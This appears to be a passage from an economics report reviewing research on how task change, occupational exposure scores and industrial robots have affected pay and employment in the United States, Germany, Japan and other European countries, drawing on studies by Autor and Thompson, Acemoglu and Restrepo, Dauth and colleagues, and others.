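### Matching the task lists of 1977 and 2018

Autor and Thompson next identified which tasks had changed. The 1977 dictionary and the 2018 edition of O*NET almost never use the same words for the same task, so the researchers used a language model to convert each description into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Descriptions with similar meanings have similar numbers. A 1977 task counted as retained if it had a close enough match in 2018 and as removed if it did not. A 2018 task with no close match in 1977 counted as added. The cut-off for a close match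 came from checking 600 proposed matches by hand.

Bottling-line attendants lost the task of wiping excess glue and moisture from bottles, while semiconductor processors gained the task of aligning a photographic mask on a light-sensitive layer. Some cases are less clear. File clerks stopped punching data onto cards and started entering it into computers. The method counts these as different tasks, although the clerks are still entering data.

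Autor and Thompson then had another language model sort the tasks by type. Of the tasks removed since 1977, 66% were routine, compared with 17% of those added. The routine share of all listed tasks fell from 50% to 32%, but only from 42% to 36% when weighted by the number of people in each occupation. Part of the larger drop therefore comes from small occupations with long lists of tasks.

### Results for 303 occupations

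Autor and Thompson linked these measures to pay and employment between 1980 and 2018 in 303 occupations that together cover almost all US civilian employment. The estimates separate changes in the expertise of tasks from changes in their number:

| Change in an occupation's tasks | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8% | −5% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

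As predicted, higher expertise goes with higher pay and fewer jobs, while a longer list of tasks goes with higher pay and more jobs. The pay result holds for both removed and added tasks. The employment result comes mostly from removed tasks, and the estimates for added tasks are imprecise.

A rise of 0.1 standard deviations in expertise is large in these data, since the average rose by less than 0.01 standard deviations per decade. Changes in expertise alone account for only about 3.5% of the differences in pay growth between occupations and 2.3% of the differences in employment growth. Changes in the number of tasks account for about 8% and 13%, respectively. The measure of expertise is crude, and better data might show a stronger relationship. The evidence so far suggests that expertise is one influence on pay and employment, but that most of the variation is due to other things.

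These are correlations, and a growing occupation might gain new tasks for reasons unrelated to automation. For a stricter test, Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977, before most of the computerization happened. About half the occupations would have gained expertise, and the rest would have lost it. Relative pay then rose in the first group and fell in the second. This helps explain why pay in routine occupations did not fall consistently, even though employment in them shrank.

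The same test gives a weaker result for employment, with no clear relationship when all the occupations are included. A strong relationship appears only after Autor and Thompson exclude four occupations in which employment collapsed: telephone operators, office-machine operators, textile-machine operators, and operators of lathes and milling machines. They attribute the collapse almost entirely to automation and imports. The model assumes that some generic tasks always remain for people, but too few remained in these occupations.

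Two of the four are factory occupations, so the employment prediction is least reliable for manufacturing. The evidence for US production workers as a whole is also mixed. Their expertise rose about half as fast as the average, which should have led to slower pay growth and faster employment growth. Their real pay did stagnate, while average pay grew by about 6% per decade. But their share of employment, which was 16.6% in 1980, fell by about 2.1 percentage points per decade.

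### Technology skills in German occupations

The American comparison covers a period when most new technology meant computers and conventional robots. A German study is closer to Industry 4.0. Genz, Gregory and Lehmer (2026), in *AI-Powered Skill Classification*, used BERUFENET to measure how many of an occupation's skills involve different generations of technology. They sorted the skills into three classes:

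- manual skills, for work without digital technology, such as laying tiles
- digital skills, for technology that people control indirectly, such as computer-controlled machine tools or accounting software
- frontier skills, for technology that carries out work autonomously, such as collaborative robots, digital twins or machine learning

An occupation's score in each class is the share of its listed skills that belong to that class. If an occupation has 20 skills and five are frontier skills, its frontier share is 25%.

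BERUFENET gives only short titles for skills, so Genz and colleagues had a language model write a description of each of the 8,775 skills. They classified 809 skills by hand and used half of them to train a program, which they tested on the other half. It classified skills correctly 79% of the time, counting production and service skills separately. It was least accurate with digital production skills, and more than a third of the skills it put in that class belonged elsewhere.

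In 2023, the average German worker's skills were 42% manual, 38% digital and 20% frontier. The frontier share was 32% among production-related skills, compared with 14% for services. The table shows how much factory occupations differ.

| Occupational group, 2023 | Employees | Manual | Digital | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechatronics, energy electronics and electrical engineering | 905,000 | 14% | 36% | 50% |
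| Technical development and production planning | 1,052,000 | 13% | 46% | 41% |
| Machine-building and automotive technology | 1,577,000 | 38% | 29% | 33% |
| Metal-making and metalworking | 1,063,000 | 50% | 32% | 18% |
| Plastics and wood processing | 452,000 | 61% | 21% | 17% |
| Food production | 751,000 | 77% | 14% | 9% |

The label "manual" is misleading because the class includes every skill that involves neither digital nor frontier technology, such as managing people and social therapy. The 42% therefore does not mean that Germans spend 42% of their working time on manual labour.

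The frontier share also does not measure working time. Genz and colleagues compared their measure with a 2024 survey in which employees estimated how much time they spent with each type of equipment. Across 36 occupational groups, the correlation was 0.79 for digital technology but only 0.31, and marginally significant, for frontier technology. BERUFENET's experts may list a new technology as a skill before many workers use it.

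Between 2012 and 2023, the average frontier share within occupations rose by 6.7 percentage points, while the manual share fell by 4.8 points and the digital share by 1.9. The frontier share rose in 914 of the 1,181 occupations that existed in both years. Among drivers and operators of vehicles and transport equipment, the share rose from 2% to 27% as navigation systems and automated machinery spread. Some of the overall change comes from new specialties within occupations rather than from changes in existing jobs.

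An occupation's frontier share can fall without its technology becoming less advanced. IT consultants had 15 frontier skills in 2012 and 16 in 2023. But their full skill list grew from 20 to 26, mostly because of new digital skills, so their frontier share fell from 74% to 62%.

### The U-shaped link to employment

Genz and colleagues then compared the change in frontier share with employment growth in the 36 groups. The relationship is U-shaped: employment grew most in groups whose frontier share changed very little or rose a lot. The fitted curve is lowest at an increase in frontier share of about 12 percentage points.

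The pattern is weak. The curve accounts for 15% of the differences in employment growth, and neither of its two terms is statistically significant for workers as a whole. The terms are significant for some groups, including people without vocational training and people with university degrees.

IZA@LISER Network's *How frontier technologies are reshaping jobs in Germany* (2026), a summary of the study, suggests that frontier technology may complement highly specialized work and leave some manual and service jobs largely unaffected. But the fastest-growing group on the left side of the U was computer science and IT, which went from about 550,000 workers to nearly a million. Its frontier share fell slightly because its skill lists grew longer. The left side therefore partly reflects a highly technical occupation that already had many frontier skills, which makes the explanation about unaffected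 manual jobs less convincing.

The frontier share also does not show whether the technology replaces workers or helps them. A skill such as operating collaborative robots is on the list because people in the occupation need it. If the same robots eliminated other jobs, those jobs would be missing from the employment figures. IZA@LISER Network therefore warns against reading the rise in frontier skills as a direct risk of job loss.

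### From 47% to 9%

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* made exposure scores famous. It appeared in a journal in 2017 after circulating for several years. Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a program to predict the label from nine O*NET measures of things that were difficult for computers, such as finger dexterity and originality, and applied it to the other occupations. They estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerization, meaning a probability above 70%.

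The method gives everyone in an occupation the same probability. Suppose ten machine operators work at a plant. Five mostly load machines, and a robot could do 95% of their work. The other five mostly set up machines and trace faults, and a robot could do 55% of theirs. The average is 75%, so with a cut-off of 70% all ten jobs count as high-risk. If researchers score each job separately, only the five loading jobs do.

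In *Revisiting the risk of automation* (2017), Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn accounted for differences within occupations by using a survey in which workers reported what they did at work. They found that only 9% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. When they ignored those differences, they got 38% from the same data, so the differences explain most of the gap with Frey and Osborne's estimate. Few people have jobs made up almost entirely of automatable tasks, even in occupations where the typical worker does many of them.

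The 9% figure is a better estimate than the 47%, but both estimate what machines could do, not how many people would lose their jobs, although people often read the 47% that way. Both also depended on what researchers in the 2010s thought would be difficult for computers, including originality, where the human advantage is now much less secure.

### A new measure for robots

More recent exposure scores mostly concern AI software. Scores for robots have relied largely on patents or counts of installed machines, which reflect the programmed industrial robots of past decades. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, October 2026) presents a measure meant to cover the robots that companies are now trying to build, which would handle unfamiliar objects and move in unfamiliar places.

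Sartor and colleagues used 78 academic, industry and government documents to list 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects, moving over ground and sensing force. A language model then rated how closely each capability relates to each of O*NET's 52 abilities, on a scale from 0 to 4. It rated each pair 20 times, from the viewpoints of a robotics engineer, an occupational therapist, an industrial engineer and a safety inspector. The researchers converted the average ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and, for each ability, added them up across the 16 capabilities. Spatial orientation scored highest, at 11.75, and written expression lowest, at 0.31.

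An occupation's exposure is the average of these totals, weighted by how much the occupation needs each ability:

exposure = Σ (R × importance × level) / Σ (importance × level)

An occupation's exposure is the average of R, the total for each ability, weighted by the ability's importance times its level in O*NET. Suppose an occupation uses only two abilities, manual dexterity (R = 7.00) and written expression (R = 0.31). If importance times level is 0.6 for dexterity and 0.1 for writing, exposure is (4.20 + 0.03) / 0.7, or about 6.0. If the weights are swapped, it is about 1.3. Sartor and colleagues then rescaled the results so that the average occupation scores 0 and one unit is one standard deviation.

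Pile-driver operators rank first among the 774 occupations, followed by sewing-machine operators, and university teachers of foreign languages rank last. Production occupations average 0.98, behind construction, farming and transport. On a comparable scale for AI language models, production occupations average −0.80. The two rankings of job families are almost the reverse of each other, with a correlation of −0.93.

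To see how exposure varies with pay and education, Sartor and colleagues sorted the occupations into 20 equal groups by each characteristic:

| Characteristic | Exposure in the lowest group | Exposure in the highest group | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wage | +0.23 | −0.65 | −0.42 |
| Required education | +0.85 | −1.22 | −0.71 |
| Importance of creative abilities | +1.29 | −1.07 | −0.85 |

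Robot exposure is therefore highest in work that pays less and requires less education, while exposure to language models tends to rise with pay and education. The link with pay is the weakest of the three, and some well-paid jobs are highly exposed to robots. Airline pilots, for example, rank 14th because flying depends heavily on abilities that the measure connects with robots.

The measure gives each occupation a single score, so it has the same weakness that Arntz and colleagues found in the 47% estimate. It also adds up capabilities separately, although many tasks require several at once. To fit a soft seal into a housing, for example, a robot has to see the seal, grip it and sense the force on it at the same time. Sartor and colleagues mention a different approach by Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff of the AI company Anthropic, who rate whether robots demonstrated today can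 do each physical task in O*NET. Their ratings are closer to current technology but leave out what robots may be able to do later.

### Why exposure does not predict job loss

Sartor and colleagues call their scores an upper bound on where automation could affect work. They also advise treating the scores as a ranking, because language models tend to order occupations roughly correctly but score them too high or too low. A score of 0.98 therefore cannot be converted into a percentage of production jobs, and the upper bound applies to the kinds of work robots might reach, not to the number of workers affected.

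The scores deliberately leave out cost, reliability, safety rules and installation time, which can greatly affect whether a robot is worth buying. Sartor and colleagues cite research on computer vision which found that only a minority of the tasks exposed to AI would be cheaper to automate at current costs. Another study they cite found that AI was deeply integrated in only 11% of the large American companies in the S&P 500.

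Even if every exposed plant bought the machines, the exposure scores would not show what happened to workers. Sartor and colleagues say their measure does not distinguish robots that replace workers from robots that complement them. A highly exposed welder might lose the job, or supervise robots and earn more. The outcome for welders as a group also depends on how large the productivity effect is.

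Bookkeeping clerks and stock clerks both did many routine tasks in 1980, so a score based on those tasks would have rated them similarly. Over the next 38 years, however, one occupation lost almost a third of its jobs and the other nearly tripled in size. To predict that in 1980, someone would have needed to know how much expertise the remaining tasks would take and how much more bookkeeping and stock-handling employers would want.

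## Robots and employment across industries and regions

Economists study how factory robots affected employment by comparing industries or regions that received many robots with others that received few. These comparisons measure what happened to jobs, whereas exposure scores rate what machines could do in an occupation. Of the four best-known studies of this kind, one found that robots reduced employment in the United States, one found no overall change in Germany, and one found an increase in Japan. The fourth compared industries in 17 countries and found no effect on total employment.

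Most of this research uses robot counts from the International Federation of Robotics, which are based on yearly surveys of robot suppliers. The federation defines an industrial robot as a machine that runs automatically and that people can reprogram for different tasks, so it excludes cranes, conveyor belts and textile looms.

### Comparing industries

Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels pioneered the use of these counts in *Robots at Work* (2018), which compared industries in 17 countries. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Graetz and Michaels found that robots raised productivity and wages but reduced the employment of low-skilled workers. They found no effect on total employment, according to *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* by Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021).

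Acemoglu and Restrepo made a similar comparison of 19 US industries between 1993 and 2007. For each additional robot per thousand workers, an industry's wage bill fell by 0.92% relative to other industries. Its output still grew faster, and its labour share fell by about 0.8 percentage points. The industries with the most new robots were therefore producing more with less labour, not simply shrinking. The task model predicts this result when the displacement effect is larger than the productivity effect.

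Studies that compare industries miss jobs gained or lost outside the industry that adopts robots. If a car plant replaces its welders with robots, it may hire a software contractor, and the restaurant where the welders ate lunch may lay off a cook. Neither job is in the car industry, but regional studies count both if they are near the plant.

### How the regional design works

Nobody has counted the robots in each American or German region, so economists predict the number from the region's mix of industries:

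robot exposure of a region = Σ (industry's share of the region's jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

Suppose car makers across the country add 50 robots per thousand workers and all other industries add one. A region with 20% of its jobs in car making has an exposure of 0.20 × 50 + 0.80 × 1 = 10.8 robots per thousand workers. A region with 2% has an exposure of about 2. The researchers then check whether employment grew more slowly in the first region than in the second.

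Acemoglu and Restrepo use the industry mix from before robots spread, because robots may have changed the later mix. They also subtract the robots that an industry would have bought to keep up with its own growth. For example, if an industry starts with 10 robots per thousand workers and its output grows by 20%, they subtract two robots per thousand workers. This adjustment makes little difference, because most industries had few robots in 1993.

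The prediction of a region's exposure to robots assumes that an industry adds robots at the same rate everywhere, so a car plant in Michigan and one in Tennessee count as equally automated. As a partial check, Acemoglu and Restrepo looked at the locations of robot integrators, the firms that install and program robots, and found more of them in regions with higher predicted exposure.

### Separating technology from other causes

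Industries also buy robots for reasons other than better technology. If American car makers bought robots because unions had pushed up wages, for example, the higher wages might have reduced employment even without the robots. A comparison of regions would then overstate the job losses caused by robots.

Acemoglu and Restrepo dealt with this by using robot adoption in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. If car makers in all these countries added robots at about the same time, it was probably because robots had become better at building cars, since American wage disputes do not affect factories in Italy. They used the European figures to predict each US region's exposure to robots, then estimated the effect of only the predicted exposure. Economists call the European figures an instrumental variable.

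The method fails if something else, such as Chinese competition, hit the same industries on both continents. The researchers controlled for this, along with the age and education of the population, the size of the manufacturing sector and the share of routine jobs. In the two decades before 1990, when there were few robots, employment and wages in the regions that later became highly exposed followed the same trend as elsewhere, so these regions were not already in decline.

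### United States, 1990–2007

Acemoglu and Restrepo divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. They estimated that, relative to other zones, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.39 percentage points (about six jobs per robot) and hourly pay by 0.77%.

Only a little over a third of the lost jobs were in manufacturing. Most of the rest were in construction, shops and personal services, probably because people who had lost work or pay spent less locally. The losses fell mainly on machinists, assemblers, welders and people who move materials, and no other occupational group clearly gained jobs. About three-quarters of the additional people without work stopped looking for a job, so they were not counted in the unemployment rate.

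The same researchers estimated that Chinese imports reduced the share of people in work by about one percentage point, two and a half times as much as robots did. Investment in computers and other equipment had no negative effect, which fits the task model's distinction between automation and better tools.

### From a regional gap to a national total

The figure of six jobs per robot is a difference between regions, and multiplying it by the number of robots does not give the number of jobs the country lost. Consider two regions with equal populations, one with many new robots and one with none. Ten years later, the share of people in work is two points lower in the exposed region than in the other, although they started level. Several histories are consistent with this gap:

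| History | Exposed region | Other region | Gap | National change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots destroy jobs locally | −2 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Robots create jobs elsewhere | 0 | +2 | −2 | +1 |
| Some of each | −1 | +1 | −2 | 0 |
| Both regions lose jobs | −3 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

All figures are percentage points. Employment in the other region could rise because robots make cars cheaper, leaving people there with more money for other things. It could fall if the region's factories lose customers to the automated ones. The regional comparison gives −2 in every row because it measures only the difference between the two regions, which leaves out anything that changes employment equally in both.

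To estimate the national effect, Acemoglu and Restrepo had to add a model of trade between regions. They assumed that robots reduce the cost of a task by 30% and that one robot does the work of three people, and took other values from earlier research. In this model, people everywhere benefit from cheaper goods and the profits on robots, so the national effect is about half the local one. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and pay by 0.42%, with 3.3 jobs lost per robot, or about 400,000 by 2007.

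The local estimate depends on the data and the assumptions behind the instrument. The national estimate also depends on the trade model, and Acemoglu and Restrepo advise treating it with more caution.

### Germany, 1994–2014

Dauth and colleagues applied the same design to 402 German counties. Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States, and its social security records allowed the researchers to follow individual workers for 20 years. The researchers used robot adoption in seven other European countries as their instrument. The table shows the estimated effects of one more robot per thousand workers.

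| Sector | Change in the sector's employment | Jobs per robot |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | −0.47% | −1.7 |
| All other sectors | +0.72% | +2.0 |
| Total | +0.07% | +0.3 |

The total effect on employment is statistically indistinguishable from zero, because gains in services offset the losses in factories. Nearly all the new jobs were in business services, such as IT, cleaning and security, while hotels, restaurants and hairdressers hardly grew. Dauth and colleagues mention that outsourcing may be part of the reason. If a car plant closes its cleaning department and hires a contractor, the statistics show a loss in manufacturing and a gain in services, although the same people may still be doing the work.

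The estimates for the two sectors are less certain than the total suggests. Counties with similar industries tend to do well or badly together, so the 402 counties provide less information than 402 independent ones would. Dauth and colleagues report margins of error with and without an adjustment for this. With the adjustment, neither the loss in manufacturing nor the gain elsewhere is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

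### Incumbent workers and young entrants in Germany

The records also show where the fall of 0.47% in manufacturing employment came from:

| Group | Contribution to manufacturing employment |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing workers still at their 1994 plant | +0.17 |
| Manufacturing workers who moved to another manufacturing plant | −0.25 |
| People who entered the labour market after 1994 | −0.25 |
| People who had no job in 1994 | −0.09 |
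| People who came from other sectors in the county | −0.05 |
| People who came from other regions | 0.00 |

Workers in counties more exposed to robots were more likely to stay at their original plant. About three-quarters of this increase came from people who changed occupations within the plant, typically to better-paid work with fewer routine tasks. Factories seem to have adjusted mainly by hiring fewer newcomers.

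More than half of the net loss is therefore manufacturing jobs that young people would otherwise have started. Young entrants in the same counties also account for most of the growth in services. They were more likely than their peers elsewhere to have a university degree and less likely to have completed an apprenticeship. Dauth and colleagues think these young people may even have gained in the long run, but did not measure their lifetime earnings.

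They measured earnings directly for about 720,000 people who already worked in manufacturing and were aged 22 to 44 in 1994. They compared workers in industries at the 75th percentile of robot adoption (26 new robots per thousand workers) with those in industries at the 25th percentile (between five and six). Over 20 years, workers in the industries with more robots spent 171 more days at their original employer. Their total earnings were lower by 8.7% of one year's pay, or about €3,400, but this difference was not statistically significant.

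The effect on earnings varied widely by occupation. Machine operators lost about 41% of a year's pay over the 20 years. The estimates for managers, engineers and scientists are slightly positive but statistically insignificant. Earnings at the original plant rose, while earnings from other employers fell by about as much. The rise could reflect workers spending more time at the original plant, so it does not prove that everyone who stayed got a raise.

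### Japan, 1978–2017

Japanese factories installed large numbers of robots in the 1980s, a decade before most other countries. In *Robots and Employment*, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022) digitized old Japan Robot Association survey tables that record the number of robots sold and their total price. This let them calculate the average price per robot and use changes in that price, rather than robot adoption abroad, to estimate how robots affect employment.

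The method works because industries buy different kinds of robots. In 1982, makers of cars and other transport equipment spent 46% of their robot budget on welding robots and 7% on assembly robots. Makers of electrical machinery spent 3% on welding robots and 76% on assembly robots. Prices then fell much faster for welding robots than for assembly robots, so the cost of automating fell further for makers of transport equipment.

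Adachi and colleagues compared employment growth in industries with larger and smaller falls in robot prices. The size of the fall depends on which robots an industry buys. For example, if welding robots become 40% cheaper and assembly robots 10% cheaper, the average price falls by 34% for an industry that spends 80% of its robot budget on welding and 20% on assembly. It falls by 16% for an industry with the opposite mix.

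Adachi and colleagues found that a 1% fall in the price of robots increased the number of robots by 1.54% and employment by 0.44%. In the example, employment in the welding-heavy industry would grow by about 8% relative to the other. Output also rose as robot prices fell. They conclude that robots made Japanese goods cheaper, and that factories sold enough extra goods to need more workers despite the displacement.

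Using robot prices also poses a problem, because strong demand from a growing industry could push up the price of the robots it buys. Car and electrical machinery makers bought 68% of the robots sold in Japan in 2017, so their demand could well have affected prices. The results held when the researchers excluded these industries, and when they used the prices of exported robots, which depend less on Japanese demand.

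Adachi and colleagues also ran a regional analysis and compared the result with the American one. The table adds the German estimate.

| Country | Period | Effect of one more robot per thousand workers on regional employment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1990–2007 | −1.6% |
| Germany | 1994–2014 | +0.07% |
| Japan | 1978–2017 | +2.2% |

In Japan, the gains were mostly in manufacturing itself, with little change in other sectors.

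### Why the results differ

The United States and Germany differ less in manufacturing jobs lost per robot than in the total effect on employment. Of the six jobs lost per robot in the United States, roughly two were in manufacturing, compared with 1.7 in Germany. The large difference is in services, where employment fell in American regions exposed to robots and grew in exposed German regions.

German labour institutions explain part of this. Dauth and colleagues split the counties by the share of workers who belonged to a union in 1993. In the more unionized half, the increase in workers staying at their plant was twice as large as in the other half, and the loss of manufacturing jobs was about a third as large (−0.26% compared with −0.75%). These estimates are imprecise, and strongly unionized counties may differ in other ways. If robots do not lead to mass layoffs, workers keep spending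 in local shops. This would help explain why German services did not lose jobs as American services did, but not why business services grew.

Germany sells much of what it makes abroad, but a general export boom does not explain the German results, because the estimates barely changed when Dauth and colleagues controlled for growth in trade with China and Eastern Europe. Exports could still influence how robots affect employment, since a factory that sells to the whole world can expand a lot when its costs fall. In Germany, the service jobs appeared mainly where the robots were in car plants, and cars are a major German export. The Japanese results also depend on factories selling much more when their costs fall.

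Japan was also unusual in adopting robots very early and making its own, according to RIETI, a Japanese research institute for economics and trade. Making robots creates factory jobs that a country importing them does not gain.

The Japanese study used different robot data and a different instrument from the American one, and either could explain its positive result. Adachi, Kainuma and colleagues (2019) studied Japanese regions using the federation's robot counts and a design modelled on the American study. They found no clear relationship between robots and total employment, but a positive one in manufacturing. The data and the instrument may therefore account for some of the gain in total employment, but they do not fully explain why the Japanese and American results differ.

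There is also a theoretical reason to expect more positive results from studies based on robot prices. When robots become cheaper at tasks they already do, costs fall and no worker loses a task. These studies capture the effects of both those savings and new automation. Adachi and colleagues consider the savings too small to explain their findings, because robots made up only a tiny part of costs at the start of the period. They think prices mostly fell as robots became able to do more tasks.

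The choice of instrument seems to matter little in the other two countries. In Germany, the estimates are almost the same with and without an instrument. In the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo got similar results when they used all the European countries in their data or added Germany to the original five.

### Weaknesses of industry-level robot data

Researchers have to fill gaps in the federation's counts with assumptions. The federation did not assign about 30% of the robots in the American study's data to any industry, so Acemoglu and Restrepo divided them among industries in the same proportions as the rest. US figures by industry start in 2004, so the researchers had to extrapolate backwards for earlier years. Each robot also counts the same, although average prices ranged from about $44,000 in some industries to $88,000 in others.

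Bekhtiar and colleagues raised a more basic objection to the study of 17 countries. They argued that because few industries use many robots, the results rest largely on comparing those industries with ones that have hardly any. The two groups also differ in many other ways, so a difference in productivity or employment could have causes other than robots.

The concentration of robots in car making also affects regional studies. In the American data, the share of jobs in car making explains 67% of the differences in exposure to robots between commuting zones. Much of the comparison is therefore between car-making regions and the rest of the country, and anything else that happened to the car industry could distort it. Acemoglu and Restrepo tested this by estimating the effect of robots in car plants separately from the effect of all other robots. Both effects were negative and similar in size,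 at −0.46 percentage points for robots in car plants and −0.37 for all others. This is good evidence that the car industry alone does not account for the result, although the estimate for other industries has a wider margin of error.

In Germany, the same test shows similar manufacturing job losses from robots in the car industry and robots in other industries, but the gains in service jobs came from those in the car industry. The finding that German services made up for the factory losses may therefore not apply to regions that make furniture or food.

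### Newer estimates and other countries

Acemoglu and Restrepo ended their main analysis in 2007 to avoid the financial crisis. When they extended it to 2014, the fall in employment was about a third smaller, but the fall in pay was larger. One explanation they suggest is that wages kept adjusting and some of the lost jobs came back.

In *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance*, Altindag, Taha and colleagues (2026) used a very similar design for 2004 to 2016 and found that employment did not fall in exposed commuting zones. It rose among people aged 55 to 64. Early in the period, they found job losses like those in the 2020 study, but the effect later turned positive. Their main subject was applications for disability benefits, which fell by about 8 per 100,000 working-age residents for each additional robot per thousand workers.

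Robots may have become less harmful to employment as factories learned to use them, but Altindag and colleagues' study design can't establish this. Car makers bought 81% of the robots that US industry added between 2004 and 2016. The researchers calculate that their instrument, which nominally covers 19 industries, contains about as much information as two independent industries would. The period also includes the collapse and recovery of American car making around the financial crisis. The fall in disability applications remains when they control for the car industry's ups and downs, but the change in the employment effect could still partly reflect the recovery.

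These studies all cover rich countries, so their results may not carry over to China, the largest buyer of robots. The effect on jobs depends on wages, how much more a factory can sell and what other work is available. In middle-income countries that export to rich ones, robots abroad can also affect jobs. For example, a Mexican factory may lose orders because an American competitor has automated. Dauth and colleagues cite a study of Mexico by Faber (2020) that adapts the regional design to measure this exposure.

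## What happens in firms that automate

The regional studies assume that every factory in an industry adds robots at the same rate, but one parts maker may buy ten robots while its closest competitor buys none. Since the late 2010s, economists have used records of which firms bought robots to compare adopters with other firms. They generally find that adopters go on to employ more people than similar firms without robots. This doesn't prove that robots create jobs, because adopters may take customers from other firms, and firms that are already growing may be more likely to buy robots.

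### How researchers identify automation

The simplest way to identify firms that automate is to ask them. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) uses an annual survey of Spanish manufacturers that includes a question on whether they use robots in production. The answers don't distinguish a firm with one robot from a firm with a hundred.

In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) used customs records of Dutch firms' imports from 2009 to 2020, which do not depend on how firms answer a survey. They counted a firm as an adopter from the year in which its total robot imports passed about €2,500, the median in their data. This is a low threshold, since a robot can cost $50,000 to $100,000 with installation and programming, but other cut-offs gave very similar results. A firm that buys a German robot through a Dutch dealer does not appear as an importer, so it counts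 as a non-adopter, while the dealer may count as an adopter. The results held when they left out firms that re-export robots.

In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) identified French manufacturers that bought robots. To miss fewer purchases, they combined a government survey, robot suppliers' client lists, customs records, and tax files showing which firms claimed an allowance for buying robots. Among 55,390 manufacturers, they found 598 that bought robots between 2010 and 2015. These firms made up only 1% of the manufacturers but accounted for 20% of manufacturing employment.

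Data on automation spending cover automation with or without robots. Firms often automate in bursts, spending little for years and then a lot at once. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) uses these jumps in spending to identify when Dutch firms automated. Its data cover all private industries except finance, including warehouses and shops as well as factories.

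### Choosing firms to compare

Suppose a firm with 100 workers buys robots and has 120 workers five years later, while a similar firm without robots goes from 100 to 110. A difference-in-differences comparison subtracts the second firm's growth of 10 from the first firm's growth of 20 and attributes the remaining 10 jobs to the robots. This estimate is correct only if both firms would have grown by the same amount without robots.

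To measure how robots affect employment, researchers need to compare firms that adopt them with similar firms that don't, which are hard to find. In Spain, firms that adopted robots between 1990 and 1998 increased their workforce by more than 50% over the following 18 years, while firms that never adopted them cut theirs by more than 20%. But Koch and colleagues found that the adopters were already larger and more productive before they had robots. The researchers therefore used each firm's characteristics to estimate how likely it was to adopt, and gave more weight to non-adopters that had looked likely to do so. With this adjustment, robots raised employment by about 10%. The raw gap also covers a long period, so the earlier differences between firms may not explain all of the difference between the two results.

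Other studies compare firms that automate early with firms that automate later. Both groups have work that machines can do, so they probably resemble each other more than they resemble firms that never automate. However, the comparison has to stop when the later group automates too.

### More jobs at the adopters

The table shows how adopters changed relative to other firms in three European countries.

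| Country and period | Employment | Output | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 1990–2016 | +10% | +20% to +25% | −5 to −7 points |
| France, 2010–2015 | +10.9% | +20% | −4.3 points |
| Netherlands, 2009–2020 | +4% | +15% | −5 points |

The definitions vary slightly. The Spanish labour share is a share of costs, for example, and the French employment figure is for hours worked. But in all three countries, adopters' output grew much more than their employment. They needed less labour for each unit, but hired more people because they made so much more.

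In Spain, employment rose most for highly skilled workers, but it also rose for low-skilled workers. The Spanish survey also covers computer-controlled machine tools and computer-aided design. In the 2019 working paper, Koch and colleagues found that these technologies raised employment by less than robots did, and that most of this effect disappeared once they accounted for robots. Only robots reduced labour's share of costs, as the task model predicts for automation.

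In French firms that automated, the share of production workers fell by 1.6 percentage points, but the number of production workers may not have fallen. For example, if a firm with 100 workers, 60 of them in production, grew to 111 workers while its production share fell from 60% to 58.4%, it would have about 65 production workers.

The French estimate of 10.9% gives every firm equal weight, so a firm with 50 workers influences it as much as one with 5,000. When Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo weighted firms by their employment, the gain was 5.4%. That figure is more useful for estimating the change in the total number of jobs.

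In *Robots and Work*, Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun (2025) compared US manufacturing plants that adopted robots between 2010 and 2022 with other plants in the same industry and labour market. Relative to the other plants, employment at the adopters rose by about 15% and job advertisements rose by about 150%. Advertisements can rise far more than employment because a plant posts only a few in a normal year. If a plant with 200 workers goes from advertising 10 jobs a year to 25, its advertisements rise by 150%, but the 15 extra jobs are only 7.5% of its workforce. Some advertisements are also for replacing workers who leave, which doesn't add to employment.

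### When rivals lose workers

A factory that cuts its costs can lower its prices and win orders from its competitors. French adopters that exported did reduce their export prices. Suppose an industry has one adopter with 100 workers and several rivals with 300 workers between them:

| | Workers before | Workers after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter | 100 | 115 | +15 |
| Rivals | 300 | 280 | −20 |
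| Industry | 400 | 395 | −5 |

The adopter has gained 15 jobs, but the industry has lost five. Using the rivals as the comparison group would be especially misleading. Because the adopter grew by 15% and the rivals shrank by 6.7%, the estimated gain would be almost 22 percentage points. The American estimate may have this problem, because plants in the same industry and labour market are likely to compete for customers and workers. Adrianto and colleagues found that plants without robots lost employment, and they attributed the losses to the adopters.

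To measure these losses, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo calculated each French firm's exposure, meaning the share of its market that belonged to rivals with robots. Suppose a firm makes half its sales in an industry where other firms with robots have 30% of the market, and half in an industry where they have 10%. Its exposure is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%. The researchers then compared firms with the same main industry that sold different amounts in other industries.

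They found that a firm's employment fell by 2.5% for each increase of 10 percentage points in its rivals' adoption. Taking rivals into account also lowered the adopters' own gain from 5.4% to 3.5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. These estimates give the following result for an industry in which adopters account for 20% of employment, the average in the French data:

- jobs gained at the adopters: 20% × 3.5% = 0.7% of industry employment
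- jobs lost through competition: 3.9% of industry employment
- net change: −3.2%

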